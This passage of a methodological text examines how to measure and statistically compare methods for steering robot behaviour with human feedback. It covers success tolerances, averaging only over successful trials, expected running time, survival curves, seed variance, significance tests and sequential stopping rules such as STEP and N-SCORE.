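In a real product, the builders' training pairs for the local-change method could provide a first estimate, because each pair shows a change that a builder considered small but noticeable. Guan and colleagues warn that this judgement can be fairly subjective, so several builders would have to judge the same pairs.

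A tolerance can also come from what the task requires. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) sets tolerances this way for software that transcribes Greek papyri. It measures how much performance on later scholarly tasks falls as the share of wrong characters rises, and sets the threshold at the highest error rate at which a task keeps 95% of its performance, or 90% for a looser standard. For the night-time walker, the equivalent would be the largest error in softness that doesn't wake the household.

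The success rule used here treats errors in both directions alike, though the tolerance could be wider in one direction than the other. A walk that is harder than the owner asked for might wake someone, which a softer walk would not do. A car that leaves less room than requested may be dangerous, while leaving more may annoy its rider.

If neither people nor the task settles which tolerance to use, researchers can report success at several tolerances, or at all of them. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) halved and doubled its tolerances. Of its 96 trials, 88% kept their verdict at half the tolerance and 92% at double, so its conclusions depend little on the exact tolerance. The steering results changed far more. Dividing the tolerances by five to ten lowered the share of successful trials across all five methods and four tasks from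 82% to 45%. But this division is much harsher than halving, so a test at half the original tolerance would make a fairer comparison.

A steering trial ends as soon as the behaviour is within the tolerance, so researchers cannot work out the stricter success rate from the final behaviours of a looser test. A walk that stopped 0.08 from its target might have come within 0.02 after two more corrections. If researchers instead run each trial until it meets the narrowest tolerance or exhausts the budget, and record the error after each correction, they can tell when the trial would have succeeded at any wider tolerance.

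## Counting feedback only in the trials that succeed

The stricter test also changed average feedback. Each cell below gives Guan and colleagues' average for the first test, then for the stricter one, counting only successful trials.

| Method | Walker | Arm | Lane change | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-ranking | 3.75 → 7.29 | 2.80 → 7.00 | 3.95 → 6.75 | 4.17 → 8.00 |
| Global-ranking, language | 3.78 → 6.00 | 2.50 → 5.47 | 3.05 → 6.79 | 6.38 → 10.4 |
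| Local-change | 5.47 → 9.37 | 12.23 → 19.44 | 7.07 → 5.00 | 6.45 → 8.16 |
| Local-change, language | 5.16 → 6.25 | 10.75 → 10.5 | 5.78 → 8.63 | 4.17 → 7.20 |
| Preference baseline | 84.6 → 288.0 | 159.5 → 81.3 | 162.3 → 286.2 | none given |

(Two of these figures, 12.23 and 286.2, cannot be averages of whole numbers over the stated number of successes, so the table probably contains small slips.)

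A narrower tolerance makes every target harder to reach, so average feedback should rise, and it does in 16 of the 19 pairs. But on the arm, the preference baseline fell from 12 successes in 20 trials to 3, and its average feedback fell by about half, from 159.5 labels to 81.3. On the lane change, the local-change method fell from 14 successes to 5, and its average fell from 7.07 corrections to 5.00. Judged by average feedback alone, both methods would seem to have improved.

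### How hard targets leave the average

Any behaviour within the narrower tolerance is also within the wider one, so narrowing the tolerance can't make a trial succeed sooner if nothing else about the trial changes. The average feedback can still fall, because trials that now fail no longer count towards it.

The owner who tried five night-time walks succeeded in four, after 3, 4, 2 and 5 corrections. Under a narrower tolerance, the walks that took 4 and 5 corrections might fail, while the one that took 2 now takes 3 and the one that took 3 is unchanged. The success rate would then fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The average feedback over the successful walks would also fall, from 3.5 to 3, even though no walk became easier.

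Guan and colleagues give averages rather than individual counts, but their standard deviations show that the long trials did disappear. In the stricter lane-change test, the local-change method's five successes had a mean of 5.00 and a standard deviation of 0.63. The only five whole numbers that fit are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. In the first test the standard deviation was 3.49, so the counts varied much more. On the arm, the baseline's counts in the first test had a mean of 159.5 and a standard deviation of 189. Since counts can't be negative, at least one success must have taken more than 380 labels. In the stricter test, none of the three successes can have taken more than about 176.

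The same selection distorts comparisons between methods. On the arm, the global-ranking method's first average covers all 20 targets, while the baseline's covers only the 12 it reached. The eight it missed were presumably harder, so leaving them out makes the baseline look better than it should. On the lane change, the same effect favours the local-change method, which missed six targets while the baseline missed none.

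Some later studies of robot arms also average over successes only, and leaving trials out can be justified. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared how smoothly an arm approached a bowl before first touching it, and left out runs in which the arm never touched the bowl. It also recommends reporting the success rate and describing the failures. A failed steering trial is different because the user still gave feedback, which can be counted.

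### Search depth in the global-ranking method

For the global-ranking method, most of the rise in average feedback comes from the search procedure. Finding one of $K$ buckets by binary search takes about $\log_2 K$ answers, which is 2.3 to 3.3 for the five to ten buckets of the first test and 4.6 to 6.6 for the 25 to 100 buckets of the second, stricter test. The standard version averaged 2.8 to 4.2 corrections in the first test and 6.8 to 8.0 in the second.

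This estimate assumes the user searches all the attributes at once, which Guan and colleagues' loop allows because a user can name several attributes in one round. If the user corrects one attribute at a time, the corrections for each attribute add up, though some searches end early because a midpoint happens to be close enough. For two attributes, the earlier calculation gave 2.5 to 3.85 corrections in the first test. It gives 6.0 to 9.6 in the stricter test, where the three tasks with two attributes averaged between 6.75 and 7.29.

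Any reward that reliably strengthens an attribute when its target score rises would produce nearly the same averages, which mostly reflect how many buckets the researchers chose. Two studies with equally good rewards would differ by about 3.3 corrections per attribute if one used five buckets per attribute and the other used 50.

A poor reward shows up mainly in the success rate, because a search that stalls usually ends in a failed trial, which the average excludes. Stalls are more common near the extremes of an attribute, which binary search reaches last, so the excluded trials are often those that would have needed the most corrections. This may explain the snake's low average in the stricter test. The calculation predicts 8.9 to 14.4 corrections when three attributes are corrected one at a time, but the 11 successful trials averaged 8.00. Correcting several attributes in the same round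 could also explain the low average.

For the local-change method, the number of corrections depends on the distance to the target and the size of each step. The builders set the step size when they choose the training pairs, so the average feedback partly reflects a design choice.

### Expected running time

People who benchmark optimisation algorithms have the same problem, since a run that never reaches its target has no running time. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, solve it by imagining a user who starts again after every failed run until one succeeds. The average total cost is the expected running time. In the notation used here, with $f_i$ now also counting the feedback spent in failed trials,

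$$\text{ERT} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i = \bar f_{\text{success}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar f_{\text{failure}}, \qquad p = \frac{S}{N}.$$

The bars denote averages over the successful and the failed trials. If every failed baseline trial on the arm used its full budget of 500 labels, the expected running time rises from 493 labels per success in the first test to 2,915 in the stricter one, even though the average over successes falls by half.

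Guan and colleagues do not calculate this measure, but their table contains enough to work it out for the lane change. In the first test, the baseline reached all 20 targets, so its cost per success stays at 162.3 labels. The local-change method failed six times and succeeded 14 times. If each failure also costs 500, its cost per success is

$$7.07 + \frac{6}{14}\times 500 \approx 221.$$

The order of the two methods has reversed. They are equal when the penalty $c$ for a failure satisfies $7.07 + \frac{6}{14}c = 162.3$, or $c \approx 362$.

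A stuck user would stop long before giving 500 corrections. If a cab kept making the same lane change and its rider gave up after 30 corrections, the local-change method would need about 20 per success. When Yang and colleagues asked people to improve a robot arm's movement, they allowed at most ten rounds. With that limit, the local-change method would need about 11 corrections per success. For any plausible amount of patience, the method still needs far less feedback per success.

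But a rider who gives up after 30 corrections still doesn't have a comfortable lane change. Suppose that the rider then switches to the preference baseline. If the baseline needs its usual 162.3 labels for these targets, the average cost per trial is

$$0.7 \times 7.07 + 0.3 \times (30 + 162.3) \approx 63.$$

This is well below 162.3, and the combined method would reach every target if the baseline again never failed. Trying the local-change method first saves feedback as long as the rider switches to the baseline before giving 362 corrections, the break-even charge. Targets that one method fails to reach may also be harder for the other, so the real saving could be smaller.

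Expected running time also depends on assumptions that fit steering poorly. Hansen and colleagues treat runs on different versions of a problem as repetitions of the same problem. In a steering test, each trial has its own target, and some targets may be unreachable however often the user starts again. The measure then gives the feedback needed to reach some target, which may not be the one the user wants. Hansen and colleagues also warn that the measure tends to be too high when a benchmark imposes the budget and fewer than half the runs succeed, as with the figure of 2,915 labels.

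*Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes a variant that doesn't need the budget. It assumes that a failed trial uses as much feedback as an average successful one, which gives $\bar f_{\text{success}}/p$. Between the two tests, this value rises from 266 to 542 for the baseline on the arm, and from 10 to 20 for the local-change method on the lane change. Even this mild penalty for failure shows that both methods got worse. Neither version is defined when no trial succeeds.

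### Penalised averages

A penalised average divides by the number of trials instead of the number of successes. *ParamILS* (2014), a system that tunes the settings of other algorithms, counts each failure as a multiple $q \ge 1$ of the budget $B$:

$$\text{PAR}_q = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i f_i + (N-S)\,qB\right).$$

This score is defined even if every trial fails, but it requires choosing a penalty $q$. On the lane change, with a budget of 500 for both methods, $q = 1$ gives 155 for the local-change method and 162 for the baseline. With $q = 10$, a common choice in research on algorithm selection, the local-change method scores 1,505 and the baseline still scores 162. The order changes at $q \approx 1.05$, so which method ranks better depends on the penalty chosen.

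One argument for a penalty above 1 is that a run that reaches its cutoff would have needed longer, perhaps much longer. Counting it at the cutoff underestimates the time it needed, as *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) explains, and so does leaving it out. However, that argument doesn't show that ten is the right multiple for a person who wants a smoother ride.

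The penalty for failure should at least be the same for every method. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, counts each failure as twice the policy's own average time over successes. Under that rule, the baseline on the arm would score 223 labels in the first test and 150 in the stricter one. The score still improves as the method gets worse, because the penalty shrinks with the average. *ACAP* (2026) avoids this by counting every unsuccessful robot run as at least 30 minutes, so failing quickly doesn't improve a policy's score.

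A median over all trials doesn't depend on the penalty assigned to failed trials, as long as fewer than half fail. For the same reason, the median can be low even when many trials fail. In early experiments for *ParamILS*, tuning for the lowest median produced settings that timed out on a large share of problems, though still under half.

### Success weighted by cost

Research on robot navigation uses a score that needs neither a penalty nor a budget. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, which gives each successful trip the ratio of the shortest possible route to the route taken, and each failed trip zero. For steering, the equivalent is

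$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(f_i, \ell_i)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the smallest number of corrections that could reach target $i$. A method that reaches half its targets at the lowest possible cost scores 0.5, and so does one that reaches all of them at twice that cost.

$\ell_i$ is hard to find. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation benchmark set in Minecraft, uses a search algorithm to calculate the shortest route, but its model of how the player moves is only approximate. For steering, the reference could be the depth of a binary search, about three corrections for the first lane-change test. With that reference, the local-change method would score about 0.30 and the baseline about 0.02 if every success took the average amount of feedback.

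These scores give too much weight to the amount of feedback. A method that reached one of 20 targets after three corrections would score 0.05, more than double the score of a baseline that reached all 20, although a rider would probably prefer the baseline. The scores work better for navigation, where a successful robot rarely takes a route 50 times longer than necessary.

### Survival curves

All these measures reduce cost and success to one number. The alternative is to plot, for every number of corrections $n$, the share of trials that have succeeded by then:

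$$F(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}[f_i \le n].$$

The curve levels off at the success rate, and how quickly it rises shows how much feedback the successes needed. If some trials stop early for other reasons, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which comes from survival analysis in medicine. At each count, it calculates the share of trials still running that succeed at that point. A trial that stops without success contributes until it stops and is then "censored", meaning that its final count is unknown but must be larger than the count reached. When every failure stops at the same budget, the estimator gives the simple share above.

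*Fluidic Body* (2026), a study of swarm robots that a person steers by hand, used this method because analysing only finished trials would have discarded the timeouts. On an obstacle-avoidance task, three controllers had almost the same average time for completed trials, between 19.8 and 20.6 seconds. These averages could not show that the controllers differed in how often they finished.

In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) applied such curves to four policies that control a real robot arm as it moves objects between bins. A trial that runs out of time counts as censored, because the robot might have succeeded later. If the robot drops an object where it can't retrieve it, the trial's time counts as infinite, because the robot will never succeed.

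Steering trials need the same distinction between failures that more feedback might fix and failures that it would not. When the local-change method keeps returning the same walk, a larger budget would not help unless the user tried something else. The preference baseline gets a new label each time and might still succeed after 500 labels. Treating both as ordinary timeouts would make the local-change method's failures look more recoverable than they are.

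The two lane-change curves probably cross. The local-change method had reached 70% of its targets by 30 corrections, since the mean and standard deviation of its counts rule out a success that took more than 20. If the baseline had a constant chance of success with each label, as the spread of its counts suggests, it would have reached only about 17% after 30 labels. It would pass 70% after about 195 labels, and it reached 100% within 500. The local-change method would then be better for a user willing to answer fewer than about 195 questions, and the baseline for a user willing to answer more.

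When curves cross, any single number gives more weight to one part of them. In Arkhangelskiy's results, one policy ranks third by average time up to a fixed limit, but first on the same data by how often it would beat a human operator's time in a random pair of trials. For steering, the average up to a limit of $B$ corrections is the penalised average with $q = 1$, so readers could also use a published curve to calculate the score at any smaller budget.

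### The effort behind one piece of feedback

Every measure so far gives one correction and one preference label equal weight. The choice of unit also matters in navigation research. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path is not always the fastest, so a robot can score well on distance while it wastes time on sharp turns. Similarly, a count of corrections could be low even when the corrections are slow or tiring.

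Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, with ten participants giving both corrections and comparisons to a real robot arm. The 11.3% saving in time was per piece of feedback and included the time spent typing. Corrections were probably quicker because participants watched one clip for a correction and two for a comparison. Nine of the ten called corrections time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient and six found corrections convenient, and the time for a correction varied more. Guan and colleagues' users only have to pick an attribute and a direction, which should be quicker than typing a sentence.

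It is therefore reasonable to assume at first that a correction takes as long as a label. On the lane change, the local-change method's successful trials would take as much time as the baseline's only if a correction took 23 times as long as a label, which is far more than any measured difference.

The time per label varies much more between people and settings. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with partial or complete paralysis compared videos of a robot preparing a meal. In 30 minutes they completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons in a full set, or about 44 seconds per comparison. The raters employed by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds. At the slower rate, the baseline's 162 labels for one style of lane change would take about two hours.

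The same participants took 6 minutes 16 seconds to comment on the whole task in their own words and 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in a questionnaire, but they rated commenting as less mentally and physically demanding. So time is also an incomplete measure of effort.

Waiting also adds to the burden on users. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the system took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several users complained about the delay. Guan and colleagues avoided most of this delay by searching ready-made rollouts. If users had to wait 45 seconds for each new clip or pair, seven corrections would add about five minutes of waiting, and 162 labels would add about two hours.

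The amount of footage per label also matters. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that matched or beat *PEBBLE*, even though *PEBBLE* received over three times as much feedback. But each score covered an episode that was usually 300 steps long, while each *PEBBLE* label covered two 50-step clips. Three labels therefore usually cover as much footage as one score, and most of the apparent reduction in feedback disappears if feedback is measured by viewing time.

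Some researchers avoid the problem by giving each method the same amount of human time. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) compared labelling schemes this way on simulated robots. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of clips and one for comparing groups of them. The group tool produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. A steering experiment could give each user ten minutes per target and plot the share of targets reached against minutes instead of corrections.

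## Comparing methods on twenty trials, and how many trials a verdict takes

Each success rate in Guan and colleagues' tables is measured on 20 targets, a random sample of what users might want. Another sample would have given different numbers, and some of the gaps between methods might have shrunk or reversed.

### Confidence intervals for 20 trials

A 95% confidence interval gives the true success rates compatible with a result. In the exact version, the lower limit is the success rate that would produce a result at least as good as the observed one 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the success rate that would produce a result no better than the observed one 2.5% of the time. For a method that reaches all 20 targets, the lower limit solves $p^{20} = 0.025$, which gives $p \approx 0.83$, so a perfect score is compatible with a method that fails on about one target in six.

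| Successes in 20 trials | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.25 |

If only the highest plausible failure rate matters, all of the 5% risk of error can go on the upper side of the interval. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, calculate that a robot with no failures in 20 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and one with no failures in 50 trials up to 5.8%. By the same formula, the owner of a night-time walker would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5%.

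### Fisher's exact test and forty comparisons

On the snake, the global-ranking method reached 17 targets and the language version of the local-change method reached 12. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Suppose the two methods are equally good. Then the 11 failures in the 40 trials fell on one method or the other at random, and the probability that the first method got $k$ of them is

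$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{11-k}}{\binom{40}{11}}.$$

Adding the terms for $k = 0$ to $3$ gives 0.078. Either method could have come out ahead, so the p-value is twice that, about 0.16. Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in six.

On the lane change, the preference baseline reached all 20 targets and the local-change method reached 14. If both methods were equally likely to fail, the chance that all six failures would come from the same method is $2 \times \binom{20}{6}/\binom{40}{6} \approx 0.02$, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

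But the table allows 40 such comparisons, because five methods form ten pairs on each of four tasks. Even if all the methods were equally good, a threshold of 0.05 would produce up to two false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives $0.05/40 = 0.00125$.

Ten of the 40 comparisons have a p-value below 0.05. Only four are below the corrected threshold of 0.00125, and all four are between the baseline and another method on the snake. The gap of 20 to 14 on the lane change is not significant after the correction, and neither is the gap of 20 to 12 between the global-ranking method and the baseline on the arm, which has a p-value of 0.003.

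The correction is strict, and someone who chose a single comparison before seeing the data would not need it. Pooling the tasks also helps, because it leaves only ten comparisons and gives each method 80 trials. The global-ranking method then reaches 76 targets and the local-change method 58 (p < 0.001). This lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, although it is not significant on any single task after correction. The standard and language versions of each method remain indistinguishable.

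The pooled comparison with the baseline also depends on whether the snake is included. Without the snake, the global-ranking method reaches 59 of 60 targets against the baseline's 52 in the first test (p = 0.03), and 42 against 17 in the stricter test (p < 0.0001). On the walker alone, even the stricter test's 14 successes against 7 give a p-value of 0.056.

### The gap in feedback

The baseline's feedback counts on the lane change have a mean of 162.3 and a standard deviation of 184. The mean can still be informative even though the standard deviation is larger, because the standard deviation describes the spread of single trials. The uncertainty of the mean is the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials, which here is $184/\sqrt{20} \approx 41$. A rough 95% interval for the baseline's true mean runs from 76 to 248 labels.

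The same calculation gives intervals of 47 to 122 labels for the walker and 40 to 280 for the arm, where only 12 trials succeeded. All three intervals lie far above the averages of the attribute methods. The counts are probably skewed, so the limits are approximate. If the counts follow the waiting-time pattern that their spread suggests, the lower limit for the lane change rises to about 109.

The size of the local-change method's advantage is less certain than its existence. On the arm, the low end of the baseline's interval is only about three times as many labels as the local-change method needs corrections. On the lane change, the lowest plausible ratio between the two is still above ten.

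Differences between the attribute methods are much smaller, and most could be due to chance. A difference of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

| Task | Methods compared | Average feedback | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | Baseline, local-change | 162.3, 7.07 | 155 | 41 |
| Arm | Local-change, global-ranking | 12.23, 2.80 | 9.4 | 1.6 |
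| Snake | Global-ranking language, global-ranking | 6.38, 4.17 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Lane change | Global-ranking, global-ranking language | 3.95, 3.05 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Arm | Global-ranking, global-ranking language | 2.80, 2.50 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

On the snake, the language version needed 53% more corrections than the standard version, and even that gap could easily be due to chance. The local-change method really is slower on the arm. None of these calculations removes the bias from leaving out failed trials, because a standard error measures only random variation.

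### Targets, rollouts and training seeds

A measured success rate can change for three reasons. Another set of targets may be easier or harder. The same policy may behave differently when it runs again towards the same target. Retraining the reward with another random seed gives a different reward, which may stall on different targets.

The intervals above account for variation between targets and, if each trial uses fresh rollouts, between rollouts. They do not account for variation between training runs. Running 2,000 trials instead of twenty with the same trained reward would measure that reward more precisely, but would not show how the next training run would turn out.

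Guan and colleagues report one set of results for each method and no variation across training seeds. This omission affects the attribute methods more, because they can use the same trained reward in all 20 trials, while the preference baseline's 20 trials normally include 20 training runs. Both the baseline and the global-ranking method scored 20 out of 20 on the walker, but if the global-ranking method used one trained reward throughout, its interval applies only to that reward.

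Suppose that researchers train $M$ models and test each on $n$ fresh targets. If $p$ is the average success rate and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the true success rate between models, the variance of the measured rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{M} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Mn}.$$

The second term combines the variation from targets and rollouts. More trials per model shrink only this term. With $p = 0.8$ and $\sigma_{\text{seed}} = 0.06$, one model tested on 20 targets gives a standard error of 0.108. Testing it on 200 targets lowers the error to 0.066, but spreading 200 trials over ten models lowers it to 0.034.

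Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, credits Henderson and colleagues in 2018 and Agarwal and colleagues in 2021 with showing how seed variance and small numbers of runs distort conclusions in reinforcement learning. Agarwal and colleagues recommended confidence intervals and plots of the whole distribution of results instead of single averages.

The random seed affects results much more in some systems than in others. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes agents trained to reach goals in one simulated setting, all with the same network design and update rule. Their success rates ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 depending on the seed, although they had performed similarly in training.

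*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports the opposite for four other goal-reaching environments, where it calls seed variance small. The average variance ranges from 0.0025 to 0.0043 across those environments, which corresponds to standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.07. These are small compared with the differences the paper studies, but at least as large as a gap of 0.05 between two steering methods.

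A ranking can be more stable than the scores behind it. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained robot policies on top of four image encoders, networks that turn camera images into features, using three seeds for each encoder. The encoders ranked in the same order under all three seeds. But the best encoder's lowest score was 28.22% and the runner-up's highest was 28.44%, so training only one policy per encoder, with a different seed for each, could have reversed the top two.

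Differences between seeds can also be ordinary trial noise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) tested three training seeds of a robot policy for 40 trials each. On one task, moving a cylinder, the final success rates ranged from 82.5% to 92.5%. A single policy tested in three groups of 40 trials would typically show a spread of about nine percentage points, so the seeds may have had the same underlying success rate.

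To tell the two apart, researchers can test the same model again. Cowling did this with a low-cost robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket, starting from ten fixed arrangements of the balls. Two tests of the same trained model differed by two successes on average, while two runs of ten fair coin tosses differ by about 1.8 heads on average. Fixing the arrangements therefore did little to reduce the variation, and a gap of two successes in ten between different models would be little evidence that one is better.

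*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) found that four training runs of SmolVLA, a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, differed by more than this noise would explain (p = 0.04), so the seed mattered. The four models were trained on the same 200 demonstrations, yet they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. The seed may not have mattered for ACT, a policy trained from scratch, because the differences between its runs were within chance (p = 0.11).

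The four SmolVLA models had almost the same error on held-out demonstrations, within about 1%, so this quick check did not show which model would fail to move. Guan and colleagues' test on held-out clips could have the same weakness, since agents steered by two rewards that order clips equally well might still stall on different targets.

Simulation makes it practical to repeat tests on a large scale. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated each of 50 robot policies three times, on the same 1,150 episodes and with the same random seeds. The highest and lowest success rates for a policy still differed by a median of 1.39 percentage points. When two models differed only in their training seed, the median gap was 1.74% of their average success rate, but the largest was almost 25%. A study that trains each method once will usually avoid a gap that large, but will occasionally mistake one for a difference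 between methods.

One way to include retraining is to make it part of every trial. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tests a system in which a language model sets up a robot's learning problem, and counts each complete run of generation and training as one trial. Ten such trials give a wide interval, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 0.72. But the interval reflects the variation in generation and training that a new user of the system would face, which repeated tests of one finished policy would miss.

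### Paired tests on shared targets

Fisher's test treats the two groups of trials as independent. If all five steering methods were tested on the same 20 targets, as Guan and colleagues' description suggests, a paired test can compare two methods target by target. Some targets, such as a very soft walk, may be hard for every method, and pairing prevents differences in target difficulty from skewing the comparison.

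McNemar's test uses only the targets that one method reached and the other missed. If the methods are equally good, each such target is as likely to favour one as the other. On the lane change, the baseline reached every target and the other method missed six, so all six favour the baseline. The p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 0.03$.

The strength of the evidence from 17 against 12 successes on the snake depends on which targets each method missed. If both missed the same three, the global-ranking method succeeded on five targets where the other failed, and the reverse never happened, for a p-value of 0.06. If they had no failures in common, the split is eight to three and the p-value is 0.23. Telling these cases apart requires results for each target, which the published totals don't include.

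Pairing helps most when the methods tend to fail on the same targets, as Gao and colleagues point out, and helps little when the failures are unrelated. It would not make the difference on the snake statistically significant, since even the most favourable overlap in failures leaves the p-value above 0.05.

### Choosing the number of trials in advance

Before an experiment, researchers can work out how many trials they need to detect a given gap. They must choose the power, which is the chance that the test detects the gap if it exists. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of trials per method is

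$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For rates of 0.6 and 0.7, this gives about 356 trials per policy, the figure that Gao and colleagues report. The same formula shows how far some of the four-task comparisons were from a verdict:

| True success rates | Trials per method |
|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.85 | 49 |
| 0.70 and 0.90 | 62 |
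| 0.60 and 0.70 | 356 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 435 |

Twenty trials per method give 80% power only for very large gaps, such as success rates of 0.95 and 0.58. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap.

Testing both methods on the same targets can reduce the number of trials needed. In the best case for success rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the better method reaches every target that the other reaches, plus one more in every ten. About 80 shared targets would then be enough for McNemar's test to detect the difference.

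Robotics studies commonly use far fewer than 356 trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and warns that a success rate near one half is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about single tasks, which reduces the uncertainty to about ten points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, gives the same figure for reporting a single rate. It also cites a worked example with 20 evaluations per policy, in which a policy that led by 18 percentage points still had more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one.

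The review adds that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, however many rollouts each one gets. Similarly, more trials on the walker's step size and softness would show how well a steering method controls those two attributes, but a claim about attributes in general would still be based on only nine.

Running 356 trials takes only computing time with a scripted user, but real people would have to spend time answering, and how much depends on the method. At four seconds per answer, 356 lane-change targets would take about 72 minutes of answering with the language version of the global-ranking method and about 64 hours with the baseline.

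### Adding trials until a result appears

Researchers rarely know the gap beforehand. Someone who finds a p-value of 0.16 after 20 trials will be tempted to run ten more and test again. Each new test is another opportunity for a low p-value to arise by chance, and stopping at the first one can mean reporting a temporary fluctuation as a result. For normally distributed measurements, testing at equal intervals and stopping at the first positive raises a 5% false positive rate to about 14% with five tests and about 19% with ten.

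Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* by simulating pairs of equally good policies. When they applied Barnard's test, an alternative to Fisher's, repeatedly as the trials came in, its false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit. Their own test, STEP, allows the results to be checked after every trial.

To use STEP, the evaluator sets the false positive rate, here 5%, and a maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, a program considers every combination of successes that the two policies could have after each step, and marks each one as a verdict or a reason to continue. The program spreads the 5% evenly over the maximum number of trials. At each step, it marks as many verdicts as it can while keeping the risk of a false positive within the total allowed so far. It calculates that risk for pairs of equally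 good policies, for which a false verdict is most likely.

The number of trials needed then depends on the gap between the two success rates. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per policy with a maximum of 50, and after only 23 with a maximum of 500.

Small gaps in success rate still take many trials to confirm. A policy that had to put a carrot on a plate succeeded 68% of the time with few distracting objects and 59% with more. After 100 trials in each condition, STEP had not reached a verdict. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a real gap of that size could take up to about 500 trials. The lack of a verdict does not show that the conditions are equivalent, since 100 trials may have been too few.

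They also combined STEP with the Bonferroni correction to compare two policies on three simulated tasks. Each task had a false positive limit of 1%, so the limit for the claim about all three was 3%. STEP needed 36, 131 and 225 trials per policy, whereas fixed batches would have used 500 each. No single batch size would have suited all three tasks.

### N-SCORE and graded results

STEP accepts only passes and failures. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder and colleagues introduced N-SCORE, a test for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed. It keeps a running total of evidence that a new policy is better than an old one. The evidence starts at $X_0 = 1$, and after each pair of trials,

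$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr),$$

where $r_{1,n}$ is the new policy's score, $r_{0,n}$ is the old policy's score, and $\xi_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the evidence reacts. For a false positive rate of $\alpha$, the evaluator declares the new policy better once $X_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$.

Suppose $\xi$ stays at 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 while the old one scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The multipliers are 1.15, 0.95 and 1.30, so the evidence rises from 1 to 1.15, falls to 1.09, and then rises to 1.42. If the new policy scored 0.3 higher in every trial, the evidence would pass 20 after 22 trials.

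A win and a loss of equal size together reduce the evidence. With $\xi = 0.5$ and pass/fail scores, they multiply it by $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. A high $\xi$ speeds up clear comparisons but loses evidence in close ones. N-SCORE chooses $\xi$ for each trial using only the results of earlier trials.

The update works like a bet on the new policy. If that policy is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that $X_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. Early stopping is safe because this bound covers every moment at which the evaluator might look.

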